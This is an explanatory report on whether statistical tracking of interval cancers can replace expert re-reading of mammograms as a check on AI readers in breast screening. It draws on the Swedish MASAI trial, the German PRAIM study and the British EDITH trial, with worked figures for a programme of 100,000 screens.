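# Outcome monitoring as a substitute for expert case review of specialist AI

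## Two ways to check a specialist AI

A specialist AI performs one expert task, such as reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer. Suppose it finds no sign of cancer in a woman's mammogram. She receives an all-clear and, if she lives in Sweden, an invitation to another screening eighteen months to two years later. A tumour that the AI missed may grow until she feels a lump, or go unnoticed until her next mammogram, so for up to two years nobody knows whether the all-clear was right.

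A health service has two ways to check how often its AI misreads mammograms. In expert case review, also called re-reading, a qualified human examines a mammogram the AI has read and decides whether the AI was right. In outcome monitoring, statisticians track what happens to the women after the AI's decisions, without re-examining the images, and count how many of those given an all-clear later turn out to have breast cancer. This report asks whether outcome monitoring can replace expert case review, so that a health service could still check its AI even if few people were left who could do the AI's job. The same question applies to any specialist AI in a field where human experts exist, or existed until recently. Breast screening is the running example because it has the best outcome data: whole populations attend at regular intervals, and cancer registries record the cancers that doctors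 find between visits.

Expert case review needs skilled readers with enough time, but it is quick once they are available. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, describe a review at the South Birmingham screening service, which ran an AI silently alongside its usual two human readers for eight months. Staff then reviewed the mammograms that the AI and the readers had both flagged, and those on which they had disagreed. They did not review the mammograms that the AI and the readers had all cleared, so they would have missed any cancer among them.

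Outcome monitoring does not need expert readers, but it does need time and records that can be linked. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening. The team matched participants against the regional cancer registry and checked the patient records and pathology reports of every woman the radiologists had called back. To count the cancers that screening had missed, they planned to wait two years after the last mammogram, plus six months for late registry entries.

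### From the mammogram to the diagnosis

Most European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* cites the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer's recommendation of double reading for women aged 50 to 69, with a further step when the readers disagree. A reader who sees something suspicious can propose a recall, which means calling the woman back for further tests. Programmes settle doubtful cases in different ways. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists met to look at the images again and decide together. In Britain this step is usually called arbitration, and local rules vary. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covered two London centres, one of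 which sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every proposed recall.

Most women a programme recalls do not have cancer. Further imaging clears many of them, and a pathologist determines whether the rest have cancer by examining a biopsy, a small tissue sample.

A woman with an all-clear gets no biopsy, so if the readers missed a cancer, it comes to light later. It counts as an interval cancer if doctors diagnose it before her next screen is due. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, the radiologist who led the Swedish trial, calls the frequency of interval cancers a central measure of how effective a screening test is. But some tumours grow fast enough to appear between two screens, and the earlier mammogram may have shown no sign of them. The registry entry is the same whether the readers missed a visible cancer or there was nothing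 to see, so somebody has to look at the old mammogram to find out which happened.

Scoring a reader or an AI also requires a reference standard, which is whatever the evaluators take as the truth. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, the standard was a pathologist-confirmed breast cancer or 24 months of follow-up without cancer. The choice of standard can change the score a great deal. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months, past their next three-yearly screen, and also counted the cancers found at that screen. By this standard, two human readers with arbitration caught only 48% of 723 cancers. If the 235 cancers from the next screening round are left out, the paper's counts give about 68% for the same readers' decisions.

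### A programme of 100,000 screens

Numbers make the basic measures easier to define. Imagine a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, with two radiologists per mammogram and no AI. Its figures come from the control arm of the Swedish trial, where radiologists double-read the mammograms of 52,872 women in the ordinary way. Hernström and colleagues counted 1,027 recalls in that arm, and 262 cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, later reported 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Scaled up to 100,000 women, with a little rounding, the result looks like this:

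| | Breast cancer, found at screening or before the next screen | No breast cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 500 | 1,450 | 1,950 |
| Cleared | 176 | 97,874 | 98,050 |
| Total | 676 | 99,324 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 500 of 676, or about 74%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 97,874 of 99,324, or 98.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 500 of 1,950, or about 26%, so roughly three in four recalled women had a false alarm.

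The programme can calculate the positive predictive value as soon as it has the biopsy results. It can also closely estimate the specificity then, because the 176 hidden cancers among the 98,050 cleared women change that figure only in the third decimal place. It has to wait for the sensitivity, because on the day of the last biopsy it knows of 500 cancers but cannot tell whether it missed another 50 or another 500.

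A sensitivity of 74% is not unusual for two specialists working together. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German screening programme, also with double reading, found 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers at screening between 2011 and 2016. In the Danish study, the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%. The Swedish figure of 74% is uncertain because it depends on fewer than a hundred interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 68.9% to 78.3%. The Swedish radiologists also recalled under 2% of women, which is low by international standards, compared with about 4% in the London centres.

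Human readers already miss about a quarter of the cancers, and an AI that did exactly as well would give 176 women a year a false all-clear. Statisticians who monitor outcomes have to notice when that number rises. An expert who re-reads all-clears at random has to find the one mammogram in about 560 where a cancer was missed, and may well clear it again.

### What the AI does in the reading room

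How important these checks are depends on the job a health service gives the AI. In the most modest arrangement, the AI marks suspicious spots or gives a score, and a radiologist reads the image and decides.

In triage, the AI's score determines how much human attention each mammogram gets. The AI-supported arm of the Swedish trial used triage, and radiologists also had the software's marks as an aid. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others.

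An AI can also replace one of the two readers. BreastScreen NSW, the screening service of the Australian state of New South Wales, is introducing this for all first-time mammograms, as Rough (2026) reports in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*. In a Danish comparison of more than 249,000 mammograms, summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), replacing the first reader with AI cut the number of readings by 48.8%. Extra arbitration offsets some of this reduction, because the AI and the remaining human disagree more often than two humans do. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI, arbitrations rose by 53%.

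In the last role, the AI is the sole reader, and no human sees a mammogram unless the AI flags it. A Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) comes close to this. Their AI sorted the mammograms of 31,301 women. Those it rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist's opinion, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by more than 60%, cancer detection rose by over 15% and recalls rose by around 14%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. But the researchers also ran ordinary double reading on the same women, so radiologists did read the low-risk mammograms, and the comparison would have shown any cancer that a radiologist spotted after the AI had rated the mammogram low-risk. A service that adopted the AI's part of the trial without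 the parallel reading would lose that safeguard.

This is why the choice between monitoring outcomes and having experts review cases is starkest when the AI is the sole reader. When the AI is an aid, sorts mammograms for human readers, or reads alongside one of them, ordinary work produces some expert case review at no extra cost, because a human gives an opinion on the same image and the service can see immediately where the two disagree. That opinion is worth less if the radiologist has already seen the AI's marks. A sole reader produces no such review, and in the programme of 100,000 screens it would issue some 98,000 all-clears a year on images that no human had examined. Biopsies would still show which recalls were correct, but to check the all-clears the service would have to pay radiologists to re-read the images or wait for interval cancers to appear.

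### Why the question arises now

Health services are short of people who can read mammograms. The United Kingdom has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast of 40% by 2028. Demand is also growing because recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes for Germany. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, add that double reading doubles the labour, although the vast majority of examinations are negative. Governments are considering AI to ease the workload, and a British trial of AI tools with 700,000 women is under way, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*.

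The shortage affects checking as much as reading. Radiologists in the control arm of the Swedish trial made 109,692 readings, which corresponds to about 207,000 a year in the programme of 100,000 screens. An AI as sole reader would remove most of these. Re-reading each of its all-clears once would add back about 98,000, nearly half of the original work, and would need the specialists the service already lacked. The supply may also shrink further, because radiologists learn to read mammograms by reading very large numbers of them, and fewer doctors will get that practice if an AI does most of the reading. It is disputed whether AI assistance also erodes the skill of those already trained, and *Augmentation or erosion* reviews this dispute for medicine in general.

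There are roughly three views on how to check a specialist AI. Some people think outcomes are enough, because screening is meant to find cancers in time and cancer registries directly record how often it fails. Others want experts to keep reading the cases themselves. The European Society of Breast Imaging leans this way in its recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi et al., 2025, *ESR Essentials*), which describe every commercial AI tool as at best an aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule. A third view is to use statistics for routine monitoring and the experts' limited time for selected cases. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani et al., 2026) proposes something close to this, with software that tracks shifts in the AI's inputs and outputs before the true diagnoses are known, and a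 measure of the AI's uncertainty to help choose which cases humans review first.

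## The case that outcomes can replace expert re-reading

People who would rely on outcomes start from what the patient wants. A woman who attends screening wants any cancer found early enough to treat well, and a radiologist's agreement with the AI about her mammogram matters to her only as evidence of that. In the programme of 100,000 screens, 176 women with an all-clear learn before their next screen that they have breast cancer. Women are better off if that number falls after an AI takes over the reading and worse off if it rises, however many or few of the AI's readings experts would have disputed.

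Medicine already judges drugs by patient outcomes. A doctor usually cannot tell whether a blood-pressure pill prevented a stroke in a particular patient, because most patients would not have had one anyway. Regulators therefore compare the number of strokes among people who took the drug with the number among people who did not. A 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by Digital Health Insights, applied the same reasoning to AI. It argued that the American executive order on AI then in force asked developers to register their code and pass technical tests, but neglected the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) long practice of approving products based on studies of patient outcomes. A later *JAMA* article argued, as Stanford Medicine (2025) reports, that few AI tools, even among those with FDA clearance, have been tested for whether they make people healthier.

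### How far the advocates go

Neither *JAMA* paper proposes that health services stop re-reading cases. A service can measure outcomes and still pay experts to look at images, and most people who call for outcomes ask only that somebody measure them. Coleman, writing for Paragon Health Institute (2025), an American policy institute, calls testing before sale necessary but not enough, because an AI's faults may take time to appear as its data change, and wants targeted surveillance after sale. Similarly, Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that health services should introduce AI cautiously and monitor it continuously, so that they know how its effects differ between programmes and over time.

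Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, come closer to giving up expert review. They argue that radiologists and AI should do separate work rather than read the same image together. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer too much to the software and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes one arrangement the pair propose, in which a screening AI would clear the normal results and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. Nobody would then check the images the AI had cleared. But Rajpurkar and Topol also say that current evidence does not favour complete automation, and they ask for pilot programmes that measure both accuracy and patient outcomes.

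Their account of bias also applies to the usual safeguard, in which a clinician reviews and approves an AI's output before anyone acts on it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. If seeing the output distorts the clinician's judgement, the approval is a poor check on the AI. This concern doesn't apply to every expert review, because a radiologist can re-read a mammogram without seeing the AI's result.

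In a discussion published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman proposes that a US federal office certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Clinicians would not have to approve each case, but the standard would consist of competency benchmarks drawn up with medical boards and accreditation bodies. That makes it closer to a licensing examination than to a count of outcomes.

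The full position, in which an AI reads alone and the service counts interval cancers but employs nobody to review the all-clears, goes a step further than any of these people do. Their arguments still give it some support, and the argument about the reference standard probably gives the most.

### Why an expert's reading may be the weaker standard

A radiologist's reading of a mammogram is an opinion about whether cancer is present, and another radiologist may disagree. If evaluators treat that reading as the truth, the best an AI can do is match it, and they will mark the AI down whenever it finds a cancer the radiologist missed.

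Suppose an AI flags the same 1,950 women whom the radiologists recalled in the programme of 100,000, plus 44 of the 176 women whose cancers the radiologists missed. Evaluators who score the AI against the radiologists' decisions will count those 44 as false alarms, so it will look slightly worse than the radiologists. Evaluators who wait for the cancer registry will correctly find that the AI did clearly better, flagging 544 of 676 cancers, or about 80%, compared with the radiologists' 74%.

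The figure of 44 is a quarter of the interval cancers, the share that Google's mammography AI flagged in a large British test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared the software's decisions on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services with 39 months of follow-up. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Its specificity was 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%, or about nine more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, a gap the researchers had defined in advance as close enough. This comparison is with one reader, whereas the NHS uses two and an arbitration step. Still, an evaluation that treated the first reader's decisions as the truth could not have found that the AI detected more cancers.

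Some published evaluations have this flaw in a milder form. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of screening mammography, covers six studies that reported error rates. Two counted only the cancers found at screening, so when an AI flagged a cancer the radiologists had missed, the flag was recorded as a false positive. The other four followed the women for 12 or 24 months and also counted interval cancers.

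The registry records that a woman had cancer, but not whether the AI marked the tumour or a harmless shadow elsewhere in the breast, so an AI may get credit for flagging the right woman by luck. Another study in the same review checked the location through clinical review of the site of the biopsied cancer. Developers also use expert opinion and outcomes together. The makers of the AI in a large German study trained it on biopsy results and on radiologists' reports and outlines of suspicious areas, and used later screening rounds to confirm that the images labelled normal were normal.

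### What it costs to re-read everything

Advocates of outcome monitoring also point out that a registry covers every woman, while radiologists can re-read only some of the images. The supply of readers is unlikely to grow quickly. Stephen Harden, president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that more than a fifth of the country's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

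But re-reading may take less time than you would expect from the number of images. In the German study PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on a mammogram that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, reading each of the 98,050 all-clears in the programme of 100,000 once would take between about 1,100 and 1,800 hours, or roughly one radiologist's working year. This is a low estimate, since nobody reads mammograms attentively all day, and radiologists may have hurried over images tagged as normal.

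A better objection to re-reading everything is that it would find few cancers. Estimates cited by ecancer suggest that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. For the 176 women, that means 35 to 53 visible cancers among 98,050 all-clears, each already missed by two radiologists. A radiologist who spent a year on these images might find a few dozen cancers at best, while the registry would eventually record all 176. However, the women whose cancers the radiologist found could start treatment at once, a benefit the registry can't provide.

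### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best evidence that outcomes can settle whether an AI is good enough. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to AI-supported screening, in which the AI triaged cases and marked the images, or to ordinary double reading. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis. The median age was just under 54 in both groups.

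Gommers and colleagues report the main result, the rate of interval cancers over two years:

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The AI-supported method would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of the other group. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly.

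ecancer and other outlets reported the ratio as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The observed rate was indeed 12% lower, but the difference is 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 41% of such trials. MASAI therefore gives good grounds to think that AI-supported screening is not much worse than double reading, and much weaker grounds to think that it prevents interval cancers. In the programme of 100,000, the confidence interval runs from 114 interval cancers a year to 208, compared with 176 under double reading.

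Most interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, so no reader could have detected them there. If only 35 to 53 of the 176 were visible misses, the upper limit of 32 extra cancers would mean that readers with AI missed 60% to 90% more visible cancers than readers without it. The trial is not evidence that this happened, and its central estimate was fewer interval cancers with AI. But the calculation shows how much worse a reader could get before the interval cancer rate rose by 20%. Any service that monitors interval cancers will have this problem, because it comes from the outcome itself.

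The gain in sensitivity is more convincing statistically (p = 0.031), and it appeared across age groups and levels of breast density, but it is harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about as many in each should have had cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cases may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that would have been found at a later screen or would never have caused harm. Each extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helps the woman.

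The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were large or had spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The researchers present these comparisons as descriptive and do not claim that chance is an unlikely explanation. In Live Science's *A second set of eyes*, Lång calls the interval cancer rate a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. That is a reasonable view, but even this trial did not measure deaths, the outcome patients care about most, which would take many more years to count.

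### A radiologist read every mammogram

MASAI tested radiologists working with an AI, so its results provide little evidence about an AI on its own. At least one radiologist read each mammogram in the AI group, so a cancer that the software scored as low-risk could still be noticed. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, and the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, lists the same limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but praises the trial for measuring interval cancers as well as detection and recall.

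PRAIM gives a rough idea of what those human readers contribute. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and the AI tagged 56.7% of their mammograms as normal. Radiologists read these anyway and found 45 cancers, about one in 5,800. The AI also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they cleared a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. In the group read with AI support, these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms the AI had tagged as normal.

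The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms. Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers per 1,000 women than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% more in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI alone for the easy cases. But the calculation counts only cancers found at screening, so it leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The researchers expected to need two to three years of follow-up to find those.

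The tags may also have affected the radiologists. Among mammograms the AI tagged normal, radiologists reading without the AI viewer found 25 cancers in 107,164, and those using it found 20 in 154,891, so the rate was nearly twice as high without it. The numbers are small and the groups were not comparable in every way, so the difference could easily have another explanation. If the tags did cause it, radiologists who trusted them missed some cancers, and the normal-tagged group contained more cancers than were detected.

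The British trial, EDITH, will not test an AI on its own either. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The first women have now received invitations. The researchers assign each clinic day at random to ordinary double reading, an AI in place of the second reader, or AI triage. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* says that at least one human expert will look at every image.

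EDITH will also reach its first conclusions without data on interval cancers. The main analysis will compare early indicators, which are available soon after screening. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women and no more than two extra recalls. They will analyse interval cancers once the women have had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Even the largest trial in the field will therefore rely on substitutes for the outcome for several years, with human readers involved throughout to limit the harm if those substitutes are misleading.

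### What a trial has that routine monitoring lacks

The two randomised groups in MASAI attended the same sites over the same twenty months. A new X-ray machine, a rise in the number of younger women or a slow registry would have affected both groups. Any difference in interval cancers therefore came from the way the mammograms were read or from chance, and the confidence interval shows how much of the difference chance could explain.

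A health service that uses an AI everywhere has no comparison group without it. If it counts 176 interval cancers one year and 210 the next, it can compare the new figure only with its own past or with some expected rate, and it has to find out by other means whether the AI, the women screened or the record-keeping changed. The comparison with drugs supports routine monitoring less than it first appears, because regulators trust a drug mainly on the basis of randomised trials with concurrent control groups. They use reports from ordinary practice to look for problems that the trials were too small or too short to find.

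PRAIM shows how a comparison group can mislead when patients aren't assigned to it at random. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the images tagged normal in it and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better tools for difficult cases. As a result, women with cancer were more likely to end up in the group without AI. The team learned of this habit from feedback sessions with radiologists and the software company, abandoned its original analysis and chose a statistical method to correct for it. The AI group's detection rate was about 8% higher than the other group's before the correction and 17.6% higher after it. The correction seems sound, and the researchers tested it in several ways, but they could not have learned from the outcome counts alone that they needed one.

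A drug also stays the same after its trial, but an AI may change. The company behind PRAIM's software updated it ten times during the study and changed the underlying AI models three times. Google's system stayed at one version, but researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging an image when they moved it from past mammograms to a trial run on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, because the data had shifted. A service that counts interval cancers two years later would often be judging software it no longer uses.

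A service could keep a control group after the trial ends, for example by using EDITH's method of sending a random tenth of clinic days to two radiologists who work without the AI. In the programme of 100,000, that would take about 20,000 readings a year, far fewer than re-reading every all-clear, and it would protect the comparison from most changes in the patients or the machines. But a group of 10,000 women would produce only about 18 interval cancers a year, too few to reveal any but a large difference. The service would also still need radiologists who can read mammograms without help, a skill that outcome monitoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

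## The case that experts must go on re-reading cases

Radiologists' professional bodies are the main defenders of expert case review. In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop that discussed autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations by itself, as a sole reader of mammograms would. The American College of Radiology and RSNA (2020) replied in a joint letter that such algorithms "should not be implemented at this time", according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that imaging equipment and settings vary widely between sites, and that there was no defined way to ensure an algorithm kept performing well over the years. They wanted the FDA to wait until physician-supervised AI was more widely used and had a documented safety record.

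The bodies have since become less categorical. In January 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint paper. The American College of Radiology reports that the paper asks for each AI model to be re-evaluated at least once a year, and RSNA reports that it also suggests how to assess whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use. The Australian and New Zealand college, one of the five, asks its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

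The American College of Radiology (2025) accepts in a December 2025 letter to the FDA that busy clinics cannot monitor AI without automation. But it says that automated monitoring can be flawed, so experts must review the cases on which the AI and the radiologist's report disagree. When the automated figures suggest a problem, local experts can find the cause and decide what to change. In a letter about a proposal to exempt some AI devices from review before sale, the College (2026) asks that manufacturers supply those devices only to sites whose clinicians can interpret the images without the software.

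These documents call for experts to go on examining cases where something suggests an error, and for clinicians to keep the skill to do so. None calls for a second reading of every case. *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Siontis, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for medicine in general. It calls physicians "uniquely positioned" to notice subtle faults that automated monitoring may miss, but it is a commentary and has no data on how often physicians do so. The idea is still plausible, because people and AI tend to make different errors. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that the two kinds of error only partly overlap, since human errors often come from fatigue, distraction or a lapse of perception, and AI errors often come from unfamiliar kinds of cases or missing context.

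Radiologists have an obvious interest in concluding that radiologists are necessary, so their reasons count for more than their endorsement. The College's national registry, Assess-AI, also depends on the expert readings that outcome monitoring would have to replace, because it compares the AI's results with radiologists' final reports, which the College calls the primary clinical reference standard. If an AI read mammograms alone, the registry would have no such reports to compare it with. That is a good reason not to rely on Assess-AI to monitor an AI that reads alone, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of monitoring.

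### Sorting the interval cancers

A better argument is that outcomes show that something went wrong but not what. An interval cancer in the registry may be a tumour that the readers missed on the earlier mammogram or one that was not visible on it.

To tell these apart, radiologists re-read the woman's last screening mammogram, along with the mammogram from the time of her diagnosis if there is one. In a careful review, they first look at the screening mammogram alone and record whether they would have recalled her. They then use the later images to locate the tumour and look again at the same spot on the earlier one. If the spot looks normal, they class the case as a true interval cancer. If it shows something so slight that a competent reader could reasonably have let it pass, they class it as minimal signs. If it shows an abnormality that should have led to a recall, they class it as a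 visible miss, or false negative. Programmes name and divide these classes differently, and some have a separate one for tumours that do not show even on the mammogram at diagnosis.

Suppose that a quarter of the 176 interval cancers in the programme of 100,000 screens were visible earlier, the middle of the usual estimate of 20% to 30%. That makes 44 visible cancers and 132 that nobody could have seen. The table compares an ordinary year with three invented ones:

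| | Visible on the earlier mammogram | Not visible | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 44 | 132 | 176 |
| The AI misses twice as many visible cancers | 88 | 132 | 220 |
| The AI is unchanged, but more women have fast-growing tumours | 44 | 176 | 220 |
| The AI misses twice as many, but fewer women have fast-growing tumours | 88 | 88 | 176 |

A service that counts just interval cancers would see 220 in two of these years and could not tell that the AI was at fault in only one of them. In the last year it would see an ordinary total and have no reason to look further, although the AI had become twice as likely to miss a cancer it should have caught. A radiologist reviewing the earlier mammograms would notice the difference, and would need to look at images from only 176 to 220 women instead of about 98,000.

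The review depends partly on hindsight. A radiologist who knows that a woman developed cancer looks harder at her earlier mammogram, and one who knows where the tumour grew looks hardest there. A faint shadow that most readers would pass over in routine work then looks like a missed sign, so the review tends to overstate how many of the missed cancers were visible. A service can reduce this bias by mixing in mammograms of women who stayed healthy and not telling the reviewers which are which. But these reviewers may overlook the same faint signs as the original readers did.

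Hindsight also affects claims about what AI could have caught. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) summarises a review led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. In studies that re-examined old mammograms, AI identified between about 5% and 78% of the interval cancers that had left subtle signs, depending on the study, the system and the method. Hannah Milch, a co-author of the review, stresses that finding a cancer on an old image is very different from showing that AI would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

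The classes also depend on what people can see. In one study in the UCLA review, an AI gave its highest risk scores to 39.4% of the women who later had an interval cancer, on the last mammogram before the diagnosis. Three screening rounds earlier, it had done so for 23.1%. These percentages mean little without the share of healthy women who got the same scores, since an AI that gave everyone the highest score would reach 100%. Still, if some AI systems respond to real patterns that radiologists cannot see, human reviewers will class some cancers as true interval cancers even though a better AI could have caught them.

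### Comparing rates without sorting

Advocates of outcome monitoring can answer that a service does not need to know which cancers were visible if it can compare two groups. Each group's interval cancers are the sum of its visible misses, V, and the cancers that nobody could have seen, U. When chance decides which women go to which group, U will be about the same in both. The difference between the two totals is then an estimate of the difference in V, and no radiologist has to classify anything:

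(V₁ + U₁) − (V₂ + U₂) ≈ V₁ − V₂, if U₁ ≈ U₂

Outcome monitoring let the Swedish trial compare 82 interval cancers with 93 without anyone re-reading a mammogram. It avoids hindsight bias and gives an AI credit for catching cancers that human reviewers would have called invisible, because each one caught lowers the number of interval cancers.

But the invisible cancers still make the comparison less precise. With 176 interval cancers in each of two groups of 100,000 women, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about 19 cases from chance alone. If radiologists could perfectly separate visible from invisible cancers, and the service compared only the 44 visible misses in each group, the standard deviation would be about 9. An AI that missed 50% more visible cancers would add 22 cases, which is barely more than one standard deviation for the full totals but about two for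 the visible misses. Real reviewers make sorting mistakes, which would remove some of this advantage.

The reply also depends on a comparison group, which a service that uses the AI for every woman lacks.

Even so, a screening service does not always need to know the cause of a bad result. If women whose mammograms the AI reads have clearly more interval cancers than women whose mammograms two radiologists read, the service can go back to the radiologists and leave the explanation to the AI's developer. Regulators can likewise withdraw a drug before anyone understands how it harms patients. But a service that no longer had enough radiologists to go back to would have to choose between an older version of its AI and a competitor's, and it would want to know whether either had the same fault.

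### Harm that outcomes record too late, or not at all

Counting an interval cancer may help women screened later, but it comes too late for the woman who has it. A radiologist who re-read her mammogram soon after screening might have recalled her within weeks.

This argument supports prompt re-reading of all-clears but not the review of interval cancers, which also starts after the diagnosis. The benefit of prompt re-reading depends on who has already read the mammograms. Under double reading, two radiologists have passed every cleared mammogram, so a third reading would find little. If an AI is the sole reader, no radiologist has read the mammograms, and even an ordinary reading would find some cancers. In the German study PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,800 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. At that rate, they would find about 17 in the 98,050 all-clears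 of the programme of 100,000. The true number would probably be higher, because PRAIM's AI tagged only the clearest 57% of mammograms as normal, and a sole reader would also have to decide the harder ones.

Some errors are never recorded as bad outcomes. If an AI misses a slow-growing tumour and the next screen finds it, the programme records a cancer found at screening, which looks like a success. A service can correct this by following women past their next screen, as the London study did when it counted 235 such cancers. But the statistics cannot show how many of those tumours were visible at the earlier screen.

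In other cases there is no record to correct. RSNA (2026), in a letter to the FDA, warns that failures in radiology AI "may be silent" and appear as missed findings, late diagnoses or poor triage, whereas an ordinary device would visibly break down. If a scan waits too long in the queue and the patient recovers anyway, nobody counts the delay. RSNA's remedy is broader than re-reading. It wants the FDA to keep reviewing these products before they are sold and to let radiologists, as well as manufacturers, report faults directly.

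But experts cannot check some AI outputs by looking at the case. The American College of Radiology says that radiologists often cannot verify an AI's quantitative measurements without a great deal of manual work, and that confirming a risk score may require following patients over time. If an AI estimates that a woman with a normal mammogram has a 4% chance of breast cancer in the next five years, no expert can tell from the image whether 4% is right. Checking the estimate requires the later records of many women with the same score.

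### Finding the fault

If an AI starts to fail, somebody has to find out why. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, describes in its appendices cases in which an AI went wrong or could go wrong. These cases are useful for judging what re-reading adds, although the College did not write them for that purpose. The guidance says that the ideal standard for checking an AI is a pathology result or the patient's final outcome, with the radiologist's report as a possible substitute.

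In the first case, which the College labels hypothetical, an emergency department uses an AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan, but the AI is not approved for children and does not move it up. The radiographer who takes the scan notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the AI will flag it. A radiologist finds the scan several hours later. The department keeps the AI for adults and changes its system so every child's head scan goes straight to the top of the list.

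Here a person who could read the scan found the error. An outcome count might well have missed it, since one child's delay would hardly change the department's statistics. But to explain the failure, the staff had to look beyond the scan, at how the list worked and what the radiographer had assumed. The guidance also mentions a real warning from the American College of Radiology in 2022 about an AI that failed to detect a brain haemorrhage in a child, and it cites research that found no clear information on whether 41% of AI devices were suitable for children. A hospital could avoid this fault by checking the AI's approval before installing it.

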